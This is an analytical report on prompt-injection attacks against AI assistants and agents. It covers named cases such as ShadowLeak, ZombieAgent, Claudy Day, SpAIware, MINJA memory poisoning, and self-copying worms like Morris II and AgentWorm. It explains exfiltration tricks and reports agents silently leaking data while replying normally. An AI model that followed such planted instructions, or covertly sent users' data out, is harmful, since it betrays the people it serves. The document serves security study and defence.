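Microsoft could fix the two Markdown filters by adding the missing notation, but the browser had correctly enforced its list of approved domains. Such a list controls only where a request goes first, so one approved service that forwards requests can make the whole list ineffective.

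Lists of approved domains also go out of date. In September 2025, Noma Security described ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce had let one of its approved image domains expire, and the researchers registered it and collected data about sales prospects in their server's log. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control on the links its agents can produce.

### ShadowLeak: requests from the provider's own servers

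In EchoLeak, the request left from the employee's browser, where an employer might see or block it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a leak that did not pass through the user's device. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on their recent emails, Deep Research read the attacker's email, found an employee's name and home address in another message, and opened a web address containing them. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the employer's web filter and laptop monitoring software had nothing to inspect. Nothing appeared on the user's screen.

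Radware, a security company, found that ChatGPT's two outbound routes had different rules. OpenAI limited which image addresses the chat window could load, but the researchers saw no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. An analyst who tested only the images would have concluded that ChatGPT's outbound access was restricted.

At first, the model refused direct requests to send personal data to an unknown site. In later attempts it sometimes opened the address but left the data out. The attack became reliable once the email asked for the data in encoded form and presented the encoding as a security measure. Radware reports success in 100% of repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. The office-style email that OpenAI says worked half the time matches Radware's almost word for word. Radware used several versions of the email, which may explain the different success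 rates.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it.

### ZombieAgent: choosing from prepared addresses

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI next stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as it found it, but an attacker could no longer have it add a name or a password to the address.

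Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes a way around this rule. The attacker's email contained a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses one after another, without changing any of them, and the attacker read the text from the order of the requests. OpenAI fixed this on December 16, 2025.

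The information is in which address the model chooses, since the addresses contain nothing secret. With N addresses to choose from, each request carries at most log₂ N bits. Radware's alphabet has 37 symbols (26 letters, 10 digits and a space), so the limit is log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits per request.

That is very slow compared with ShadowLeak, which sent a full name and home address in one request. An attacker can speed it up by preparing a web address for every pair or triple of symbols, but the list of web addresses grows much faster than the speed. The table shows what it would take to steal a random 40-character string made from the same 37 symbols.

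| Each address stands for | Addresses needed | Bits per request | Requests for 40 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 209 |
| One symbol | 37 | 5.2 | 40 |
| Two symbols | 1,369 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Three symbols | 50,653 | 15.6 | 14 |

Requests may also arrive out of order, so Radware prepared a separate address for each symbol in each position, such as one for "a" in first place and another for "a" in second place. Ten positions need 37 × 10 = 370 addresses. (Radware's formula gives 360 because it leaves out the space.) Picking one of 370 addresses conveys about 8.5 bits, but 3.3 of those only give the position, so each request still carries 5.2 bits of stolen text.

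Slow channels are mainly a risk to short secrets. At one character per request, a 3,000-character email would take 3,000 requests, which someone might notice, but a password, a customer's name or the answer to "is the merger going ahead?" would take far fewer.

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude, with a similar flaw. The rule limited Claude's tool for fetching web pages to addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, but it also let the tool follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul built a site that gave Claude one link per letter, then another set of links on each page that followed, so he didn't have to prepare hundreds of addresses in advance. He got the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

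### The Gemini calendar: writing where the attacker can read

In January 2026, The Hacker News reported that Miggo, a security company, had found a way to leak data from Google's Gemini through calendar events, without a request to an unknown website. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with an injection in its description. When the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation, created a new calendar event containing a summary of the victim's private meetings, and gave the victim a harmless answer.

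Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event. If the settings had kept it private, the injection would still have written the summary, but the attacker couldn't have read it. The leak therefore depended on a sharing option that an administrator might have chosen years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

All the traffic in this attack went to Google Calendar, so a list of approved websites would not have stopped it. Google could have shown the user the new event for approval, but the user would also have needed to know who else could see it. Google has fixed the flaw.

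### Claudy Day: the one permitted domain

*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack on Claude.ai that the security company Oasis Security named Claudy Day. The victim clicked what looked like a normal search result for Claude, which opened a chat with the prompt already filled in, much as in Reprompt. Part of the prompt was invisible to the victim and contained instructions to search their past chats for something sensitive and send it out. Claude read these instructions along with the visible text when the victim pressed Enter.

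Sending the data out was the hard part, because the sandbox where Claude runs code could connect only to a short list of destinations. Most were for installing software packages or reporting usage statistics, but the list also included Anthropic's own API, which programs use to call Claude.

Luz first considered having Claude send the stolen text to the API as a prompt, using an access key from the attacker's account. The text would have reached that account, but the attacker couldn't have read it because Anthropic doesn't show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. Luz then found that the API also accepts file uploads. An attacker can't download an uploaded file, but they can consistently get its contents by opening a new conversation and asking Claude to output them.

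The two attempts used the same domain and the same key, but only the second was a leak. A list of domains can't distinguish the two attempts, or the victim's account from the attacker's. The sandbox could distinguish the accounts by checking the key and accepting only keys that belong to the user.

The upload route is also much faster than ZombieAgent's, which sent data one character at a time. It allows files of up to 500 megabytes.

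Anthropic fixed the invisible prompt before Luz published in March 2026. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary updated that May, lists fixes for the other issues as still in progress. Oasis Security's later report, *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, confirms that Anthropic has dealt with the misleading search result but describes the upload route as still available. PromptArmor had found the same route in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, in January.

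Other approved services have the same weakness. Willison describes an attack on the email app Superhuman, which allowed images from the Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there that records data sent in a web address, and an injection used this to copy dozens of emails into an attacker's form. Superhuman has fixed the flaw. The default list of permitted websites in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service for recording web requests and showing them to whoever set up the page.

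### Silent Egress: leaks that the reply doesn't show

In most of these attacks, the user got a normal answer while the data left. In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how often this happens in a small laboratory test. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model that they ran on their own computers.

In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's software fetched the page into the context, which also held a secret. The page contained an injected instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server with the agent's web request tool. The researchers put the injection in four different parts of the page, with and without a redirect, and asked for the secret either whole or split into four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

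| | Whole secret | Split into four |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a request reached the researchers' server | 238 of 240 (99%) | 185 of 240 (77%) |
| Runs in which the first request contained sensitive data | 97% | 26% |

Overall, the agent sent a request to the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those its reply gave no sign of it. In 120 other runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. A company that checked only its agent's replies to users would have missed nearly all of these leaks, but a record of outgoing requests would have shown every one.

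Splitting the secret is a way to avoid filters that look for a complete password or key in a single request. The paper reports that sensitive data appeared somewhere in the first three requests in 16% of the split runs, which is less than the 26% for the first request alone. The two figures can't both be right under the paper's definition, because any run with a leak in its first request also has one in its first three. Also, a request reaching the server doesn't show that all four pieces arrived.

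Lan and colleagues also tested several defences, running the simplest attack 30 times against each. A firm instruction to ignore commands in web pages reduced the success rate from 100% to 67%, and marking the page as untrusted data had no effect. A list of approved domains blocked every request. But they had deliberately picked a server that was clearly off the list, so the test doesn't cover a relay like the one in EchoLeak or an attacker's account on an approved service.

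Two filters that looked for secrets in outgoing requests also had perfect results, but these are hard to interpret because the agent stopped trying to send anything when one of them was on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model was avoiding the filter, but the filter acts only after the model has written its request.

The 88% isn't an estimate for current products, because the model was small, its instructions were minimal and the secret was in plain view, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Later evidence is mixed. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a model leaked data in up to 100% of trials through OpenAI's API but in none of 48 trials in the ChatGPT product, and doesn't establish why. Willison reports an evaluation in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of Anthropic's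 2026 models in Claude Code's auto mode.

Willison would like independent confirmation of that result. He also describes a route that he doubts any such mode could block. An outside package's instructions could tell the agent to run a second package before testing the code. The second package could send the data out itself, so the model would never write a suspicious request.

The finding that replies look normal probably applies more widely than the 88% figure does, because a web request leaves no trace in any model's reply unless the model mentions it.

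### Safe Url: allowing only addresses that were already public

OpenAI's main defence for web requests is a mechanism called Safe Url. It doesn't try to decide whether a website is trustworthy. It checks whether the exact address was already public, independently of the user's conversation:

1. A crawler records addresses that it finds on the public web, as a search engine does. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
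2. When ChatGPT is about to open an address on its own, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT opens it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells ChatGPT to find another way or shows the user a warning and lets them decide.

If an injection gets ChatGPT to put Ana's salary into an address, that address almost certainly didn't exist on the public web beforehand, so it won't be in the index. OpenAI preferred this check to a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Safe Url also covers browsing in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and in Deep Research, where ShadowLeak had found no limit.

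Safe Url makes ZombieAgent harder but not impossible. The attacker's prepared addresses have to be in the index before the attack, but Rehberger points out that anyone with a reasonably large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and could teach the model which page stands for which character. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this too, according to Embrace The Red. Every address passes the check, but the model's choice of address still reveals one character, or about five bits of information.

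Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could stop an agent from opening the same page twice in a session, or save each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit sends no new request. With one page per letter, the attacker then couldn't spell a word with a double letter. Radware's position scheme would still work for short secrets because it already uses a different address for every position, but the attacker would need 370 indexed pages instead of 37.

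A second gap concerns addresses that the user types, which Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats as safe for the rest of the session. This makes sense if the user wrote them, but a link that fills in the user's prompt could make ChatGPT treat an attacker's address as safe too.

Safe Url covers only data in web addresses. An agent with this protection could still email a secret, write it into a shared calendar or upload it to an approved service. Safe Url also works only where developers have applied it. Rehberger found that OpenAI had left its earlier check out of the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone, so an image that the website blocked could still leak data through those apps.

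## How long does the influence last, and can it spread?

An injection can influence a model for as long as the system keeps the attacker's text and loads it again. Closing a chat empties the context window, but a copy may remain in a saved memory, a file or a search index, where a later session can read it. The text can also spread to other people's agents if the model copies it into something those agents read.

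ShadowLeak took an employee's name and home address in a single session, so *The Promptware Kill Chain* seems too mild in describing a one-interaction attack as a nuisance compared with a persistent one. But a persistent injection gets another chance every time the user opens a new chat, and by then the model may have data and tools it lacked before.

### What survives a session

| Where the text stays | How it gets there | When the model reads it again |
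|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The assistant saves a fact or preference about the user | Usually in every later chat |
| Summary of a long conversation | The agent's software shortens the history to make room | For the rest of the task, or longer if the software keeps the summary |
| Indexed documents | Someone uploads, shares or emails them | When a question resembles the text |
| Records of past tasks | The agent stores what it did | When a new task resembles an old one |
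| Notes and instruction files | The agent writes them, or anyone else who can write to the folder | When the agent opens the file or starts in that folder |

A saved memory can affect any chat because it loads regardless of what the user asks. An indexed document is retrieved only if it matches the user's question, so the outsider's document in GeminiJack had to look relevant to something an employee might ask. Summaries mix text from several sources, so an instruction from a web page may end up looking like part of the user's plan.

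Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds tool descriptions, plugins and skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load) to the places where an instruction can be stored and take effect later. He also points out that deleting a malicious email doesn't remove a memory the agent has already saved from it, so someone has to find and clear that memory separately.

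### One attack in two sessions

Suppose Ana asks her assistant on Monday to summarise a supplier's web page. An injection in the page makes the assistant falsely record in its memory that Ana wants copies of her invoices sent to an address the attacker controls. On Wednesday she connects her mailbox. On Thursday she asks the assistant to send this month's invoices to her accountant, and it also sends copies to the attacker.

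| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant read a stranger's text? | Yes, the web page | Apparently not |
| Can it read private data? | No | Yes, the mailbox |
| Can it send anything out? | No | Yes, by email |
| Result of checking this session alone | Nothing to steal and no way out | No untrusted source |

Each session passes the lethal trifecta test on its own, but together they complete the theft. The attacker also didn't need to know on Monday that Ana would connect her mailbox, because an injection already in memory can use any access the assistant gains later.

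In the graph, the saved preference should count as text that the supplier's website could have written, even though the assistant wrote it down.

### SpAIware: a leak that outlasts the chat

Johann Rehberger's SpAIware attack, which made the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's later conversations to an attacker, combined a newer problem with the image leak that he had reported in 2023. OpenAI had partly fixed that leak on its website but not in the app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* gives the timeline:

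- In May 2024, he reported that an injection could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.
- In June 2024, he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined a planted memory with the image leak.
- In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the image leak in the Mac app.

Because the ChatGPT app could still leak data through images, an attacker who planted a false memory could read conversations the user started later. OpenAI's decision in May might have been reasonable if a false memory could only make ChatGPT give odd answers.

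The September fix blocked the channel used to send data out, but a website could still write to ChatGPT's memory. A planted instruction could therefore have stayed there until another outbound channel became available. Radware later demonstrated a similar attack, ZombieAgent, in which a stored instruction made ChatGPT leak data before it answered each question.

### Waiting for the user's next reply

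Google had a protection against planted memories. Gemini generally doesn't use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it processes untrusted content. Rehberger got around this in a test he published in 2025 with a method called delayed tool invocation, which Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains:

1. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary.
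2. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini include an instruction in the summary to save certain facts if the user replies with a word such as "yes" or "no". The summary then ends with a friendly question.
3. The user answers the question.
4. Gemini treats the reply as a request from the user and saves the false facts.

The calendar attack used the same trick to open a window when the user said "thanks". Google's protection applied when Gemini read the document, but the instruction was still in the context one message later.

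Google rated the likelihood and impact as low. The user has to keep chatting after the summary, and Gemini shows a notice when it saves something. The false facts in the demonstration were fairly harmless, such as a nickname and a wrong age.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* demonstrates a later, more harmful attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The user uploads a biography of Albert Einstein, gets a normal summary and answers a question at the end of it. Copilot then saves an instruction about passwords. When the user pastes a password into a new conversation, Copilot displays a small web page that loads a font from the attacker's server, with the password in the font's address.

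The only sign of the planted memory was a notice in small type that Copilot had updated its memory. Microsoft had turned the memory feature on by default for companies, and according to its April 2026 documentation, memory actions left no entries in the audit log. A company that discovered the leak would have struggled to find out when the instruction arrived or which document it came from. An injection could also delete memories, which would help an attacker hide the evidence.

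Microsoft reported the memory problem fixed in December 2025 and closed the font route in March 2026. Rehberger thinks the memory fix is probably more model training and filtering of incoming content. In June 2026, another researcher, Håkon Måløy, disclosed that a web page could still plant a Copilot memory when a user asked for a summary of it, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The memory followed the user between web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too.

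### MINJA: one user poisons another's answers

Some agents keep a single store of past tasks for all their users and learn from it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can poison such a store by asking questions, an attack they call MINJA.

The agents they tested save each request along with the reasoning that answered it. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the three to five most similar records and gives them to the model as examples. Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

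1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now under B's name.
2. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, looks up patient B and saves the exchange.
3. The attacker repeats the question several times, with less of the explanation each time. The agent fills in the missing part because the earlier records show it how.
4. The store now contains an ordinary question about patient A with reasoning that leads to patient B.
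5. When another user asks about patient A, the software retrieves these records and the agent looks up patient B.

The attacker types the injection in their own turn, so this is a direct injection, but the victim is somebody else. Dong and colleagues tested it on three agents:

| Task and what the attacker swaps | Model | Attack questions that planted a bad record | Victims' questions that then went wrong |
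|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records: patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records: drugs | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping: products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping: products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions: answers | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions: answers | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, the attack succeeded in planting a record 98.2% of the time and in misleading a later user 76.8% of the time. All the agents except the multiple-choice one answered unrelated questions about as well as before, so a company wouldn't notice the attack from a general fall in quality.

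The stores were small, which probably helped the attacker. They held at most four records at the start, and most tests used only 50 harmless questions alongside the attacker's 15. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 in a further test, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rates for swapping drugs and products stayed above 80%. A busy hospital's store would hold far more records, and the researchers didn't test one that large.

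A large memory store may not be much protection if the attacker can write convincing records. Matsuoka describes an attack called Memmorph, which disguised its records as technical facts, incident reports or company policies. It succeeded in up to 85.9% of cases with three planted records.

MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory store. Giving each user a separate store would remove the main danger, which is that any user can affect all the others. Dong and colleagues argue that separate stores wouldn't stop the attack, because an attacker could take over the victim's account. But an attacker who controls the account can already read its data and use its tools, so they would gain much less from poisoning its memory.

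### Companies that plant recommendations

The attacks described so far were all demonstrations, but Microsoft (2026) found businesses planting memories in ordinary people's assistants. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of advertising.

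Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. It traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to get more mentions in AI answers. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminals.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the memory, and it notes that the effect varies between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in Copilot. The true number of attempts may be higher, though, because a search of links in emails would miss most buttons on websites.

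A planted recommendation can cause harm without private data, a dangerous tool or an outbound channel, because the harm comes when the user acts on the advice. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance director clicks such a button to get a summary. Weeks later, the director asks the AI for help choosing a cloud supplier and signs a large contract with the company that planted the memory. Nothing in the later conversation would look like an attack, and the director would have no reason to connect it with the summary.

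### What an injection needs to spread

An injection spreads when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. This requires three things:

- a source that the first agent reads and the attacker can write to
- a tool that lets the agent write or send text
- a next reader, meaning another agent that takes in what the first one wrote

The injection must also get each agent to copy it. Otherwise, the first agent may do some harm, but the next one receives no injected instructions. The translation service described earlier can't pass an injection on by itself because it returns text only to its user. An email assistant that sends replies meets all three conditions if the people it writes to use assistants of their own.

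The second agent may be able to do more than the first, because it can have different tools or work for a more senior person. It may also trust the text more. A filter that blocks email from strangers will let through a message from a colleague, even if the colleague's assistant copied part of it from a stranger. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes agents that mistook an attacker's instructions for legitimate updates from the agents they worked with.

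### ServiceNow: from a ticket to a more capable agent

In 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how an injection could gain authority in a single step. It tested Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform businesses use to manage support tickets. One agent could read and summarise tickets, and another could read, create and change records.

1. A user who could create tickets, but not read other people's, put an injection in the description of a new ticket.
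2. An administrator asked the first agent to deal with that ticket, and the agent read the description.
3. The first agent couldn't change records, so the platform searched for an agent that could and passed the work to the second one.
4. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

The attacker had few privileges, but both agents had the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents normally use the permissions of whoever starts them. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* instead summarises the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. Through the injection, the attacker gained the administrator's permissions when the first agent read the ticket, and the tools to use them when the second agent joined the task.

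In other tests, AppOmni got an agent to give an attacker's account the administrator role. That change would outlast the session even if the agent stored nothing in memory. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Administrators can prevent the attack by putting agents in separate teams or requiring a person to approve their actions. But by default, ServiceNow groups agents that share a chat channel into one team and lets them find each other, and AppOmni says administrators often don't realise this. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it benefits from the warning, but its criticism of the defaults seems fair.

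The injection reached a second agent but didn't copy itself, so it would have stopped there.

### Morris II: copying through email

Morris II, a 2024 experiment, used injections that copied themselves. It is named after the Morris worm, an early program that spread by itself across the internet in 1988. The researchers built email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting a reply. They tested the assistants on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed.

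In the attack Matsuoka describes, an assistant stored the attacker's email, retrieved it later while writing to someone else, and copied the injection into the new message along with private details from the user's other emails. The recipient's assistant stored that message and could repeat the process. In one configuration, about one in five messages from a compromised assistant compromised another assistant. In a chain of 20 assistants, the injection kept copying itself and adding private data almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

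The researchers tested only assistants they had built themselves, and in some versions a person had to send the draft. The private details also went to the next recipient, who wasn't necessarily the attacker. Self-copying text can be detected to some extent because the output resembles the input. A detector that compared the two caught every copy in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of normal messages.

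Whether such an injection keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each compromised agent compromises on average. If that number is below one, the spread dies out. If one in five attempts succeeded, an assistant that wrote to ten people with the same kind of assistant would compromise about two of their assistants, and the number of compromised assistants would grow. If only three of the ten people used one, the average would be 0.6 and the spread would soon stop.

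Looking at one kind of agent at a time can hide this growth. Suppose each compromised email assistant compromises 0.7 other email assistants and 0.5 coding agents, and each compromised coding agent compromises 0.7 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants. Neither kind could keep the injection going by itself, but with both kinds present, each compromised agent compromises an average of 1.2 others. In a similar example with invented numbers, Matsuoka gets 1.092, which falls to 0.381 once the agents are isolated from outside text and can't store it.

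### Worms in current products

By 2026, researchers had moved from testing specially built assistants to testing products that people use. *AgentWorm* targeted an unmodified copy of OpenClaw on an isolated network. A single message made the agent write the injected instructions into the file it loads at startup, follow them after a restart and pass them to other agents it encountered.

According to Matsuoka's account of the study, the whole sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five language models. Once the injection was in the startup file, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that included them. When agents passed on a link or a skill, the injection travelled more than four steps on average, in tests that stopped at five. It averaged about three steps when agents had to repeat the instructions in their own words, which lost their meaning along the way.

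Some agents passed on the injection without carrying out its harmful command, because a filter blocked the command but not the copying. A company that monitored only for harmful commands wouldn't detect these agents, but they could still infect others that lacked the filter.

Måløy's third Copilot finding of 2026, as quoted by Willison (2026), was that hidden instructions can spread from one Microsoft Word document to the next. In the demonstration, the first document contained white text on a white background, which Copilot could still read. When someone used that document as source material for a report, Copilot halved the report's financial figures and copied the hidden text into it. The report could then do the same to the next document, even after someone had deleted the original.

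Copilot could also find an infected file by itself while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material. But each step of the spread needed a person to write something with Copilot's help. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) notes that merely opening or sharing an infected file wasn't shown to set off the instructions. The spread would probably be slow as a result, though companies often start a monthly report from last month's, so Copilot could read the hidden instructions again each month.

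Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft in March 2026. According to iTnews, a change in April blocked his original wording, but a reworded version worked. On July 14, Microsoft moved Copilot in Word to a newer model, and Måløy had an attack working again by the next day. He published his account later that month but left out the exact text.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also found injections that copy themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack its other models by trying a prompt, observing the response and trying again. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports examples in which agents copied the injection into their own emails and files. This all happened in simulations, and OpenAI saw no effect outside them.

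### Has an injection spread by itself in the real world?

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a prompt injection spreading by itself outside a test. Gridinsoft says Måløy's report contains no evidence of attacks on real organisations. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such spread hasn't happened, because hidden text in a Word document is easy to miss and some products keep no record of changes to memory.

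Some similar-sounding events had other causes. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that used a language model to break into computers and install copies of itself. It spread through security flaws in the machines, without needing to inject text into an assistant, and ran only on a laboratory network. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was real, but Matsuoka classes it as neither a self-copying worm nor the result of an injection into the attacking model.

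An attacker may not need an injection that copies itself. As Matsuoka points out, a shared product or update can reach many agents at once. In the Cline case, one stolen credential was enough to publish an unauthorised release, which reached users' computers without spreading from one to another.

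## How common are complete paths, and how often do attacks succeed?

Nobody knows how often prompt injection causes real harm. Researchers have better figures for how many systems have a complete path from an attacker's text to harm, and for how often models follow that text, but people often confuse these with the rate of actual harm. An agent can have either one without the other, such as a complete path but a model that almost never follows injected instructions.

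### Counting tools and servers

The best counts of paths come from MCP servers, because many of them are public and each one supplies a description of its tools. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public directories. They looked for three abilities that closely match Willison's lethal trifecta: taking in outside content, reading private data and sending data over the network. They classified the tools in stages:

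1. A language model read the descriptions of all the tools on a server and labelled each tool with any of the three abilities it seemed to have.
2. Three people checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that might be risky.
3. The researchers had Cursor use these tools, with planted test data where possible, and checked the logs to see whether each tool really had the ability.

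The last stage confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total. They came from 370 servers, about 27% of the sample.

| Confirmed ability | Servers with only this ability | All servers with this ability |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside content | 121 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 149 | 155 |
| Sends data over the network | 89 | 96 |
| All three | n/a | 2 |

Seven more servers had two of the abilities. (The paper's subtotals differ from its totals by one or two servers.)

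The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could confirm only the tools they could run. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens for outside services that were hard to sign up for, and others needed databases or desktop programs that were costly to set up.

### Why one server says little about an agent

Only two of the 1,360 servers (0.15%) had a complete path for data theft on their own. But an agent can connect to several servers and combine their outputs in its context. If a model uses one server to fetch web pages and another to read files, instructions injected through a web page could cause it to read those files.

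Suppose someone picked servers at random from this sample. The chance of getting all three abilities rises quickly with the number of servers:

| Servers connected | Chance of a complete path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

Real users probably complete a path with fewer servers than if they chose at random, because they connect servers that are useful together, such as mail, files and web search. Some agents don't need any servers to complete a path. In the attack on Cursor through a Jira ticket, Cursor's built-in tools could already read files and send web requests.

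Zhao and colleagues also tested whether such combinations work in practice. They built ten chains of three tools each, nine of which spanned different servers, and gave Cursor ordinary requests that led it to a page or email containing an injection. Cursor ran its default model and didn't ask for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials.

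The chain that never worked looks as complete on a graph as the other nine. It combined a tool for reading web pages, one for looking up work plans and one for creating folders in a record collection. The researchers think the model was less likely to combine tools that had so little to do with one another.

The researchers then tested different models on the same chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 trials each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75. These models are now old, and the researchers used only three versions of the injection. Still, every agent had the same path, so counting paths could not have predicted the difference.

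### What other counts of servers measure

Several larger or more recent studies of MCP servers give alarming percentages, but none of them measures how many agents have a complete path.

In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers that anyone can contact over the internet, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Of the servers he tested, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard way of controlling who may log in. He also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls.

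The attacker in this study contacts the server directly and doesn't need to steer a model. The findings still matter for injection because an attacker can do far more through an agent connected to one of those shell tools. But the study doesn't show how many agents use these servers or what else those agents can reach. The figures also go out of date quickly, since 41.6% of the servers in one of Padilla's measurements had disappeared about three days later.

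Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries and scanned the servers from four of those registries. They found 833 with exploitable flaws in their code and only 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. Few suppliers therefore appear to have used tool poisoning, which means putting an injection in a tool's description to attack users.

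That study and a November 2026 report by OX Security could both be right, although they seem to conflict. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX analysed 542,207 software components and found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. These percentages cover only components that OX already considered suspicious, so they describe what malicious components contain, not how common they are. OX also sells products for securing software, which gives it a reason to publicise the larger number.

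### How a test counts a success

AgentDojo pairs a user's office-like task with an attacker's goal and puts an injection in something the agent will read during the task. Afterwards, a program checks the simulated mailbox, bank account or other application to see whether the attacker succeeded. An agent that discusses the injected instruction but doesn't carry it out counts as having resisted.

AgentDojo also measures whether the agent finishes the user's task, because an agent that stops whenever it sees something odd would be safe but useless. Zorz describes a test in which a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a specially trained model. But with the filter, the agent completed the user's task under attack only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the trained model.

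The same research found that persistent attackers succeeded more often. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the specially trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to attack. A vendor could accurately advertise the first result without mentioning the second.

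The attacker's skill matters too, as *The Attacker Moves Second* showed with adaptive attacks. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of one set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

### The newest rates

Developers publish many success rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The most useful rates come with the number of attempts the attacker had. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the security company Gray Swan's test of indirect injection. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with results for newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cover the tracker.

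| Model | Published | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
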